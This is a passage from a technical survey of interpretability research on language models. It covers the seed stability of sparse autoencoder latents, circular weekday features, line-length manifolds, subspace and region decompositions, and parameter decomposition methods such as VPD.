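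So a high interpretability score does not show that a latent reflects anything the model learned, though this doesn't mean that the latents of trained models are artefacts. The scores measure how well descriptions match the latents' activity, not how the latents affect the output. The Texas-to-California swap does test an effect on the output, and a random transformer could not provide this kind of evidence because it has no correct answer to change. The scores of random and trained transformers were also less similar in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

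Stability across seeds distinguishes trained from untrained models better than description quality does. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most became unstable, over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many latents still had good descriptions. Recurrence across seeds therefore seems to depend on structure the model learned in training, though this control covers only one small model.

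### Directions that the model itself singles out

All these comparisons are between dictionaries. Another approach is to test whether the model responds differently to feature directions than to other directions, regardless of which SAE the features came from. Theory suggests it should, because a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore respond more to a shift in its activations along one feature than to an equal shift along a blend of two.

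Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They took layer 2 activations on 30 short prompts, rotated each towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the residual stream moved in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect. For each direction, the researchers recorded the angle at which the median effect passed a threshold, and did the same for blends of two directions in varying proportions.

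Let x and y be the pushes along the two directions when a blend reaches the threshold, each divided by the push that direction needs on its own. The researchers fitted

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle, and only the total size of the push matters. If p is larger, blends need a bigger push. An even blend, where x and y are equal, needs a total push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times what either direction needs alone. This factor is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3, and at most 1.41 for any larger p.

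| Directions | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between the activations for prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that have large effects on later layers. Differences between random prompts are the strictest control, because they come from real activations, as contrastive directions do, and lack only a shared concept.

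The contrastive result held in five other models, and the exponent p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. An exponent above 2 matters because superposition requires the model to single out more directions than it has dimensions, which it could not do with p = 2.

The effect is small, since an even blend of two SAE latents needs only about 4% more push than either latent alone. In a toy network with known features, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. The low values of p in language models might therefore come from imprecise directions, although the toy network is very unlike a language model. The resistance to small pushes may also have another cause, such as a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones.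 A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

This is still evidence against the idea that any set of axes would work equally well. The additivity tests are further evidence, since learned latents had more additive effects than random blends of them. But the SAE result comes from the 33 most active latents of a single dictionary, and frequently active latents are the most likely to recur across seeds. Measuring p separately for stable and unstable latents would show whether the result also holds for latents that appear in only some runs.

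### From "not unique" to "not valid"

A description can be correct without being the only correct one. A surveyor can describe a field with axes that run north and east or with axes along its hedges, and both descriptions give the same area. The surveyor can convert either description into the other without losing any facts about the field.

The same can happen with latents. Suppose two seeds cover the same three dimensions of an activation with different directions:

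| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 |
| Strengths for the activation (5, 2, 2) | 5, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 1 |
| L1 penalty | 9 | 9 |

Both sets reconstruct the activation exactly. They have the same L1 penalty on every activation for which all the strengths are positive, so the training loss on such data is the same for both. The cosine between any latent in one set and any latent in the other is either 2/3 or −1/3, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 the sets have no latent in common.

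Suppose a later neuron reads the first number, 5. In seed 1's dictionary, one latent supplies all of it and the others supply nothing. In seed 2's, two latents supply 2.67 each and the third subtracts 0.33. Each dictionary correctly predicts the effect of removing one of its own latents, and in both, removing all three lowers the neuron's input to 0. The neuron therefore depends on this three-dimensional space in both dictionaries, but a single latent is responsible only in seed 1's.

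An explanation that changes with the seed is therefore acceptable if different runs only describe the same thing in different coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 features lay in one plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered roughly the same plane, even though the directions within it changed.

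In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. Many different dictionaries can span a space that large, so two runs that share it may still explain a given output differently. Real SAEs also leave different errors, so no exact conversion between them exists. A better test would be to build attribution graphs for the same prompt from several seeds and compare their predictions about the model, such as which change to the prompt would change the answer. The choice of dictionary would be harmless if the predictions agreed, but conflicting predictions would mean that at least some of the graphs were wrong about the model.

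### Whether a dictionary only has to be useful

Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, take the pragmatic view that an SAE is one useful way to divide up activations, and that researchers should choose the SAE that suits their task. When Leask and colleagues used single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. When they removed concepts by ablating latents, larger dictionaries generally did worse. If no size is best for every task, researchers may not need to settle which dictionary is the true one.

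This defence makes usefulness the test, so SAEs have to be compared with simpler tools. On tasks with labelled examples, they have often performed worse. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE's latents identified letters as well as a linear probe did. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team then reduced its work on SAEs.

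A linear probe requires someone to name the concept and supply examples, while an SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. SAEs could therefore still be useful for exploration even if probes are better at detection. Seed dependence is also less of a problem for exploration, because a researcher can train several SAEs, collect candidate concepts from all of them and test each one by intervention.

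The pragmatic defence does not help with the safety check that Smith described, which needs a complete list of features. A third of latents appear in only one run out of nine, and a latent for some kind of deception might be among them. An auditor who trained any of the other eight SAEs would not find that latent and could not tell from the list that it was missing.

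## Subspaces, curved sets and groups of features as units

When 20 artificial features shared a plane, SAEs trained with different seeds found different directions in it but roughly the same plane. If language models contain such planes, the plane may be a better unit than any latent inside it, because it is more consistent across training runs. Larger units are harder to describe, though. A person can describe a single latent by what activates it, but to describe a plane they must specify where a point lies in it and what that position changes.

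### Features that don't split into parts

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so a definition of a larger unit has to exclude them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- the parts are statistically independent;
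- the parts never occur together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into either statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could split in the first way, and breeds of dog would split in the second if each breed had its own perpendicular direction.

Days of the week are mutually exclusive, as breeds are, so whether they form one feature or seven depends on how the model arranges them. If they had seven perpendicular directions, the other six days would have a reading of zero along Monday's direction, and the feature would split into seven. It would not split if the days were seven evenly spaced points on a circle, because the other six would all have nonzero readings along Monday's direction.

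Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. One score is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, which is 0 if the parts are independent. The other is the largest share of points that lie very close to one line, or to one flat surface in higher dimensions. Seven perpendicular directions would score 6/7, or 0.86, on the second score. Seven points on a circle would score 2/7, or 0.29, because no line passes through more than two of them. The weekday points in GPT-2 had 0.95 bits of mutual information and scored 0.48 on the second score, so "irreducible" is a matter of degree. Both scores are statistical and don't depend on what the model does with the feature.

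### Circles for weekdays and months

To find such features, the researchers grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the main directions of variation. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did in another's. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century. Among 1,000 GPT-2 groups ranked by a combination of the two scores, the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

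A circle in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months:

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as someone guessing, so it apparently doesn't use them for this task.

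In the other two models, the researchers edited the activation at the token that names the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day or month. The circle was therefore nearly sufficient to specify which day or month the prompt had named.

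For that test, they had fitted the circle to the task's own prompts. The plane from the SAE latents worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, the target answer led the original by an average score of 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted circle. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the fitted circle had almost no effect.

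They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer mostly followed the angle. In a separate test, phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell slightly towards Tuesday. Seven separate on-off latents would have no natural way to represent these intermediate times.

### One rotation instead of 49 rules

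If each weekday has a separate latent, explaining this task takes a table of 49 rows, one for each combination of seven days and seven offsets, such as "Friday plus five is Wednesday". If the days lie on a circle, one rule covers every row. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day a is at an angle of 360a/7 degrees, and moving k days ahead is a rotation of 360k/7 degrees. Friday is at about 206 degrees, and adding five days rotates it by about 257 degrees, to 463. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103 degrees, which is Wednesday's angle.

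Neither coordinate of the circle would work alone. Wednesday and Saturday both have a horizontal coordinate of −0.22, and only the vertical one tells them apart. The rotation also multiplies the day's coordinates by those of the offset:

cos(A + K) = cos A cos K − sin A sin K
sin(A + K) = sin A cos K + cos A sin K

The effects of day and offset therefore don't add. A separate term for each day-offset pair could express the same rule, but seven day latents and seven offset latents would need 49 terms, while the two circles need four products.

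The circle makes the explanation shorter because the same operation applies to every day. It would not shorten a list of which days are holidays, or of the capitals of seven countries, because each answer is a separate fact. A circle also doesn't guarantee that the model computes the answer by rotation. The interventions show that the plane carries the weekday, but they don't show that later layers rotate it. A clean rotation would work equally well from every starting day, but Mistral and Llama each got at least 18 of the 49 weekday questions wrong, so the one-line rule may describe an idealised version of what they do.

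### What the placement of features adds

The weekday circle doesn't fit easily into the usual account of superposition, in which directions overlap only because the model lacks room for perpendicular ones. On that account, a feature's direction shouldn't matter as long as the total interference stays small.

Even a perfect list of latents, with a description of each one and of when it is active, leaves out how the features are arranged, which the model may need. Someone could use the list to build a copy of the activation space by giving every latent an arbitrary, nearly perpendicular direction. The copy would contain all the features, but the days of the week would no longer form a circle with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so a later layer that rotated the circle would fail. Adding the decoder directions to the list would restore the arrangement, but a table of millions of numbers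 is no more of an explanation than the model's weights are.

Superposition does cover this in one sense, since the overlaps between all pairs of directions fix the whole arrangement apart from an overall rotation. But the total interference doesn't show which features overlap or by how much, so a theory that treats overlap only as harmful can't explain why the days are in order.

An orderly arrangement of features doesn't by itself show that the model computes with that arrangement. Correlations in text can arrange features in a circle, as they did in the toy networks where overlap was constructive. The weekday circle is better evidence of computation because researchers intervened on it, and other orderly patterns in a dictionary would need the same test. It is unclear whether a general theory will explain these patterns or whether circles, trees and clusters will each need their own explanation.

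### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed example of a model computing with such an arrangement is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. People do this task by eye, but the model receives only tokens, so it must track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly within a space of many more dimensions.

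In prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, ten latents tracked the number of characters in the current line. Each latent's activation rose and fell smoothly as the line got longer. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two latents were active at once.

The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

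A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along a single line. On a line, every linear readout rises or falls steadily with the count, so none can be strongest at an intermediate count such as 42. A curve allows later components to respond most strongly to a particular range. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would also allow this, but would use far more than six dimensions.

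Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the main dimensions of the count subspace strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced its activations with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

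The line width also has its own curve. According to Gurnee and colleagues, certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset. To see why this helps, suppose both curves were circles with one degree per character, so that a count c lies at angle c and a width w at angle w. Their dot product would be cos(w − c), which is highest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is highest when 10 characters remain. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

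Describing the same computation with latents would require a table of latent pairs for each head. If the width also had ten latents, each table would have 100 entries, and a reader would have to notice that they all follow from one offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on explanations that use separate latents.

### Describing a curve with sparse latents

Sparse latents can still be valid when a representation is curved. Gurnee and colleagues describe the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same object. Each latent corresponds to a place along the curve, and a position between two of them corresponds to a mixture of both. The researchers also needed the latents to find the curve. They made little progress when they first tried probes and interventions without an attribution graph, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent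 cleanly. The graph showed them which quantities to look for.

The geometric description also takes researchers a lot of time, and it is hard to apply when nobody can say what varies along the curve. Unlike a character count, most concepts have no obvious scale.

This defence of latents assumes that a small, orderly group covers each curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how often that happens and distinguished three cases:

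| Case | How latents represent the set |
|---|---|
| Capture | One small group spans the whole set and is active at every point |
| Shattering | Different latents cover different stretches and are rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many redundant latents overlap, and no small group covers the set |

They prove that an idealised SAE would achieve capture under certain conditions. One is that, for a set spanning k dimensions, every pair of decoder directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). The character count spans six dimensions, so its limit is about 0.09. Even 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions include pairs well above that, so the guarantee doesn't cover real dictionaries, although they might still achieve capture.

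In artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes with about four active latents per input. They shattered the shapes with fewer active latents and diluted them with many more. A single SAE applies roughly the same limit on active latents to every concept, so it would be hard to find one setting that suits them all.

The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as temperature, colour and days of the week, they chose the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of each concept's set of points these reconstructed. The score kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the set occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years,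 and others for the decade. Together these identify a year, but no latent's description shows that the years form a continuous path.

Dilution could account for some of the failures of single latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one latent is often unreliable because it pushes the activation off the curve, and that SAEs trained with different seeds may split the same curve into different pieces. Their experiments support the fragmentation more strongly than these explanations. Dilution also affects labels. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up to the line-length study, reports that SAE latents again have hill-shaped responses to position, but that their automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

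### Dividing the space by nearest neighbours

Researchers who want the larger unit itself need a way to find it without knowing the concept in advance. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces using only activations from one layer.

The method looks for subspaces in which every activation has a close neighbour. In a subspace that contains only the weekday, any two tokens about Monday are close neighbours. If the subspace also contains the language, a token about Monday in a French text has a close neighbour only if there is another French text about Monday, which is harder to find.

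The method starts with small subspaces of equal size and rotates the activation space to reduce the average nearest-neighbour distance within each subspace. It regularly measures the mutual information between subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information exceeds a set threshold. Training stops when no such pair remains. In a toy network with two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

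Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 small using five pieces of information whose role earlier circuit studies had established, such as the previous token and the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another prompt and measured how far the effect was concentrated in a single subspace. The score ranges from 0, when the effect is spread evenly, to near 1, when one subspace has nearly all of it. They calculated three versions of the score, using the raw effects, the effects divided by each subspace's number of dimensions, and the effects divided by its variance. Averaged over all five tests and three versions, their method scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. But they chose the method's settings using these same tests, and on the raw effects, the SAE clusters did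 better on two of the five.

A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the prompt mentioned his prize again, the model could complete the sentence with "Literature", from the prompt, or "Physics", from memory. One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of memory, and one 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. These subspaces played the same role across hundreds of prompts, whereas an SAE-based explanation would have to list different latents for every person and prize.

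The division is still coarse because the smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions. GPT-2 small can therefore have at most 24 subspaces, and a two-dimensional weekday circle could not have its own. The subspaces also have to be exactly perpendicular, so together they can't have more dimensions than the activation. Engels and colleagues instead suggest that models store many small irreducible features in slightly overlapping subspaces, which would rule out dividing the activation into perpendicular subspaces with one feature each.

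### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations into neighbourhoods instead. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation x in region k as

x ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀

where μ is the centre of the region and the ten directions w describe how activations vary around it. Unlike SAE decoder directions, these apply only within their own region. Rotating the ten directions among themselves gives an equally good description, so the unit is the region's subspace and not any single direction.

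The researchers trained the method on 100 million activations per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They set the number of regions to about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 and found starting centres by clustering. They then adjusted the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. One broad region in Llama covered film and fiction genres, with directions for fantasy, television series and spy stories. A narrow region covered the word "National", with directions that separated sports leagues from committees.

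To test whether the regions match what the model uses, they tried to change one variable inside the model, such as the continent a city is in. A learned selection picked which parts of each decomposition to change. The scores for Gemma-2-2B are percentages:

| Variable | SAE | Regions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
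| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer in a list | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

When only the centres were available, the first three scores hardly changed, but the last fell from 80% to 39%. The city's location therefore seems to depend on which region an activation is in, and the answer's position on where the activation lies within that region.

In most settings, moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered the models better than adding an SAE direction. In Gemma, the median score, which combines relevance to the concept with fluency, roughly doubled.

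Shafran and colleagues report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the region-based decompositions, weighted by length, and 29% of the SAE ones. This comparison is less fair than the others because the two methods were judged differently. Annotators judged a region's local part by whether an activation's neighbours shared a theme, while a language model judged SAE latents by whether an existing automatic description fitted the text.

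Regions may also handle combinations of properties badly. An activation usually belongs to one region, but a text can be French, a recipe and a question at once. Three latents can represent any mixture of these, but regions would need either separate centres for many of the combinations or local directions that repeat the same properties in many regions, as with the nine coloured shapes. Regions suit properties that exclude one another, such as the continent a city is in, better than properties that combine freely.

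### Groups of latents that are active together

A third method keeps the SAE latents and groups them into modules. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, start from a single prompt and public SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They keep the five strongest latents at each token and link latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt correlate above 0.9. They then drop latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treat each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

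With prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries, this produced modules for individual countries and for relations such as "capital". To test them, the researchers removed the modules for what the prompt asked about and amplified others. For example, a prompt about China's capital gave "Abuja" when they replaced the China module with the Nigeria one. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer:

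| Task | Change the subject | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the country task, using only the most influential latent for each subject and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. Groups therefore worked better than single latents, but one latent was enough most of the time. A module also acts in several layers, which may explain part of its advantage. In the verb task, switching the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. These relations don't make a fixed set of words more likely, and Deng and colleagues think the model may handle them in attention heads.

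The procedure did not fully determine the groups, because the researchers selected them partly by removing each one and looking at the effect, and for some tasks they merged several. On a short prompt, unrelated latents can also meet the correlation criterion, since any two that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation near 1. This may explain why some modules for the word "beautiful" included latents whose descriptions mentioned Scotland.

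### Where one group ends

All of these methods need a setting that determines how large the units are:

| Method | Unit | Setting that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Cluster of decoder directions | Cosine cut-off or number of clusters |
| Huang and Hahn | Perpendicular subspace | Mutual-information cut-off and a minimum size |
| Shafran and colleagues | Region | Number of regions, with ten directions in each |
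| Deng and colleagues | Connected latents | Correlation cut-off of 0.9 |

A strict cut-off on correlation or cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a tight group if links can form chains. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so two latents joined through a third can have a correlation as low as 0.62. After four links, the latents at the ends can be negatively correlated.

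Neighbouring regions often share a theme. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Of 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three. Using more regions mostly made them narrower and did not consistently improve steering, so the results did not identify a natural number of regions.

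The methods also disagree about what should hold a group together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by decoder cosine. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents that span a set may be nearly perpendicular and latents for distant parts of it may point in quite different directions. They use the pattern of activity instead. Marking each latent s as 1 when active and −1 when not, they fit

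P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs, h reflects how often a latent is active, and J measures how strongly two latents are tied once all the others are taken into account. J is positive for latents that work together and negative for latents that exclude one another, as separate weekday latents would. A strong tie of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

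J clearly separated nine latents for colours, weekdays and temperature by concept, but decoder cosine did not. Nine latents are too few to show which measure is better in general. On a whole dictionary, the method also found a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts, which nobody had specified. But Bhalla and colleagues regard any grouping after training as a workaround, because some latents respond to parts of several concepts and so belong in more than one group.

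Knowing which latents belong together doesn't isolate the subspace they span, because the directions of unrelated features may overlap with it. Gurnee and colleagues could remove the character-count subspace fairly safely because the model uses it on nearly every token, so it is a poor place to store other features. The model doesn't use the plane for days of the week on most text, so other features probably share it.

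Intervening on a group of features can sometimes show that its boundaries are wrong. If changing the group leaves part of the concept's effect in place, the group is probably too small. If the change disrupts unrelated tasks, the group is too large or those tasks use some of the same directions. When Deng and colleagues removed their verb modules, the model's accuracy on country facts fell from 100% to 73%, so those modules contained something the model also used for the country task.

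## Neurons and pieces of the weights as units

SAE latents, subspaces and regions all divide up activations. Activations show what information is present at a given point in the model, but the weights determine what information each layer takes in, how it combines that information, and what it outputs. Someone looking for a model's mechanisms might therefore divide up the weights instead. Another option is to return to single neurons, which most researchers set aside because many neurons each respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

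### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a model's weights as one long vector and look for mechanisms inside it. In their example, a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but a single vector with an entry for every weight could still hold it. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

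Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, writes the weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Training adjusts the components to lower three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality concerns one input at a time. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the model with only the few highest-ranking ones. The loss is the difference between this output and the original model's.
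- Simplicity penalises components of high rank, which read and write along many independent directions.

Each loss rules out a trivial answer. Without the simplicity loss, one component could contain the whole model, and without the minimality loss, each weight could be its own component. Without the faithfulness loss, the components could reproduce the model's output by a different mechanism, as a transcoder can.

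Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. One was the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, each giving one feature's direction. Each feature uses only its own column, so the correct components are five matrices, each with one of those columns and zeros elsewhere. The columns the method found had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found all five components because it gives at most two here, one per dimension.

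Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found a component for each function. The researchers tested these components by removing half of them at random. The output changed little if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but a lot otherwise. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

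The method doesn't scale, since every component is as large as the whole model. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and someone has to choose in advance how many components an input should use.

### Random and adversarial ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. They split each weight matrix W separately into subcomponents of rank one:

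W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures the activation along its direction v and writes that amount along its direction u. These resemble a latent's encoder and decoder directions, but a subcomponent has no threshold. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. A mechanism that spans several directions or layers needs several subcomponents, and someone has to group them afterwards.

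The method also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct definition. A subcomponent is causally important on an input to the extent that nobody can remove it without changing the output. A small trained network predicts this importance, g, as a number from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from none to full. The output must stay the same regardless, and a penalty on g pushes the network to call as few subcomponents important as possible.

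Removing subcomponents separately as well as together is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both are important.

The stricter test also discourages the splitting that occurs in SAEs. Suppose a model has one mechanism for French, and a decomposition replaces it with one copy for news and one for fiction. The pieces must sum to the original weights, so a third piece has to subtract one copy. On French news, the news copy alone gives the right output. Adding the fiction copy doubles the output, and adding only the subtracting piece reduces it to zero. Random ablations would expose both errors.

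The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Braun and colleagues used and in two harder ones that the earlier method could not handle.

Random ablations can miss rare combinations, though. Suppose 50 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. With random strengths, the total typically strays from zero by about 0.3. Someone who removes exactly the 50 that subtract shifts it by 5. The newest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for the most damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train it on a weighted sum of five terms:

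| Term in the loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging ablations found |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random ablations |
| Importance | Many important subcomponents on one token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Leftover weights | Any difference between the original weights and the sum |

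The frequency term is included because some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the activation was strongly positive along v and another when it was strongly negative.

### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest that anyone has fully decomposed this way. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into subcomponents. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important on each token.

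The sum of all the subcomponents is almost exactly the original model, but an explanation uses only the important ones. The table gives the average prediction loss in each case. The last column converts the loss into the share of the original training run that would have produced a model equally good at prediction:

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
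| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Parameter decomposition thus has a form of reconstruction error too. The dictionary contains nearly all the weights, but the short list of pieces used for each token omits some that affect the prediction. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a very large SAE reduced its performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training, though the two models are too different to rank the methods fairly.

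VPD did better on splitting. When the researchers allowed from half to four times the original number of subcomponents, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. The stable number is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the set is unique, because two runs could use equally many subcomponents and still divide the weights differently.

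VPD and transcoders are closer on accuracy. VPD lost less prediction accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training loss. But VPD trains on the model's output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the researchers matched the objectives, the advantage disappeared, although VPD's performance depended less on the choice of objective. VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder latents in a test where a language model had to pick the odd one out among texts, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

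Dividing the weights helps most with attention. An attention score, which was a sum over pairs of latents, becomes a sum over pairs of one query and one key subcomponent. The second attention layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. One pair accounts for much of this layer's attention to recent tokens. Removing that pair's contribution destroyed this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it, so the mechanism is spread over several heads and no single head would be the right unit.

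MLPs remain a problem for subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but gradients don't show what function connects them. Several subcomponents can feed the same neuron, and their joint effect then depends on the neuron's nonlinearity, as it does with latents. The researchers have only preliminary evidence that these interactions are simple.

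They also edited the model by changing one subcomponent, which was important almost only after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o" next, and it did. But a small conventional fine-tune on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked this example because it looked easy.

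Scale is the biggest obstacle. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the models in these demonstrations are 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models, for which public dictionaries of latents already exist.

### Training a model with few weights

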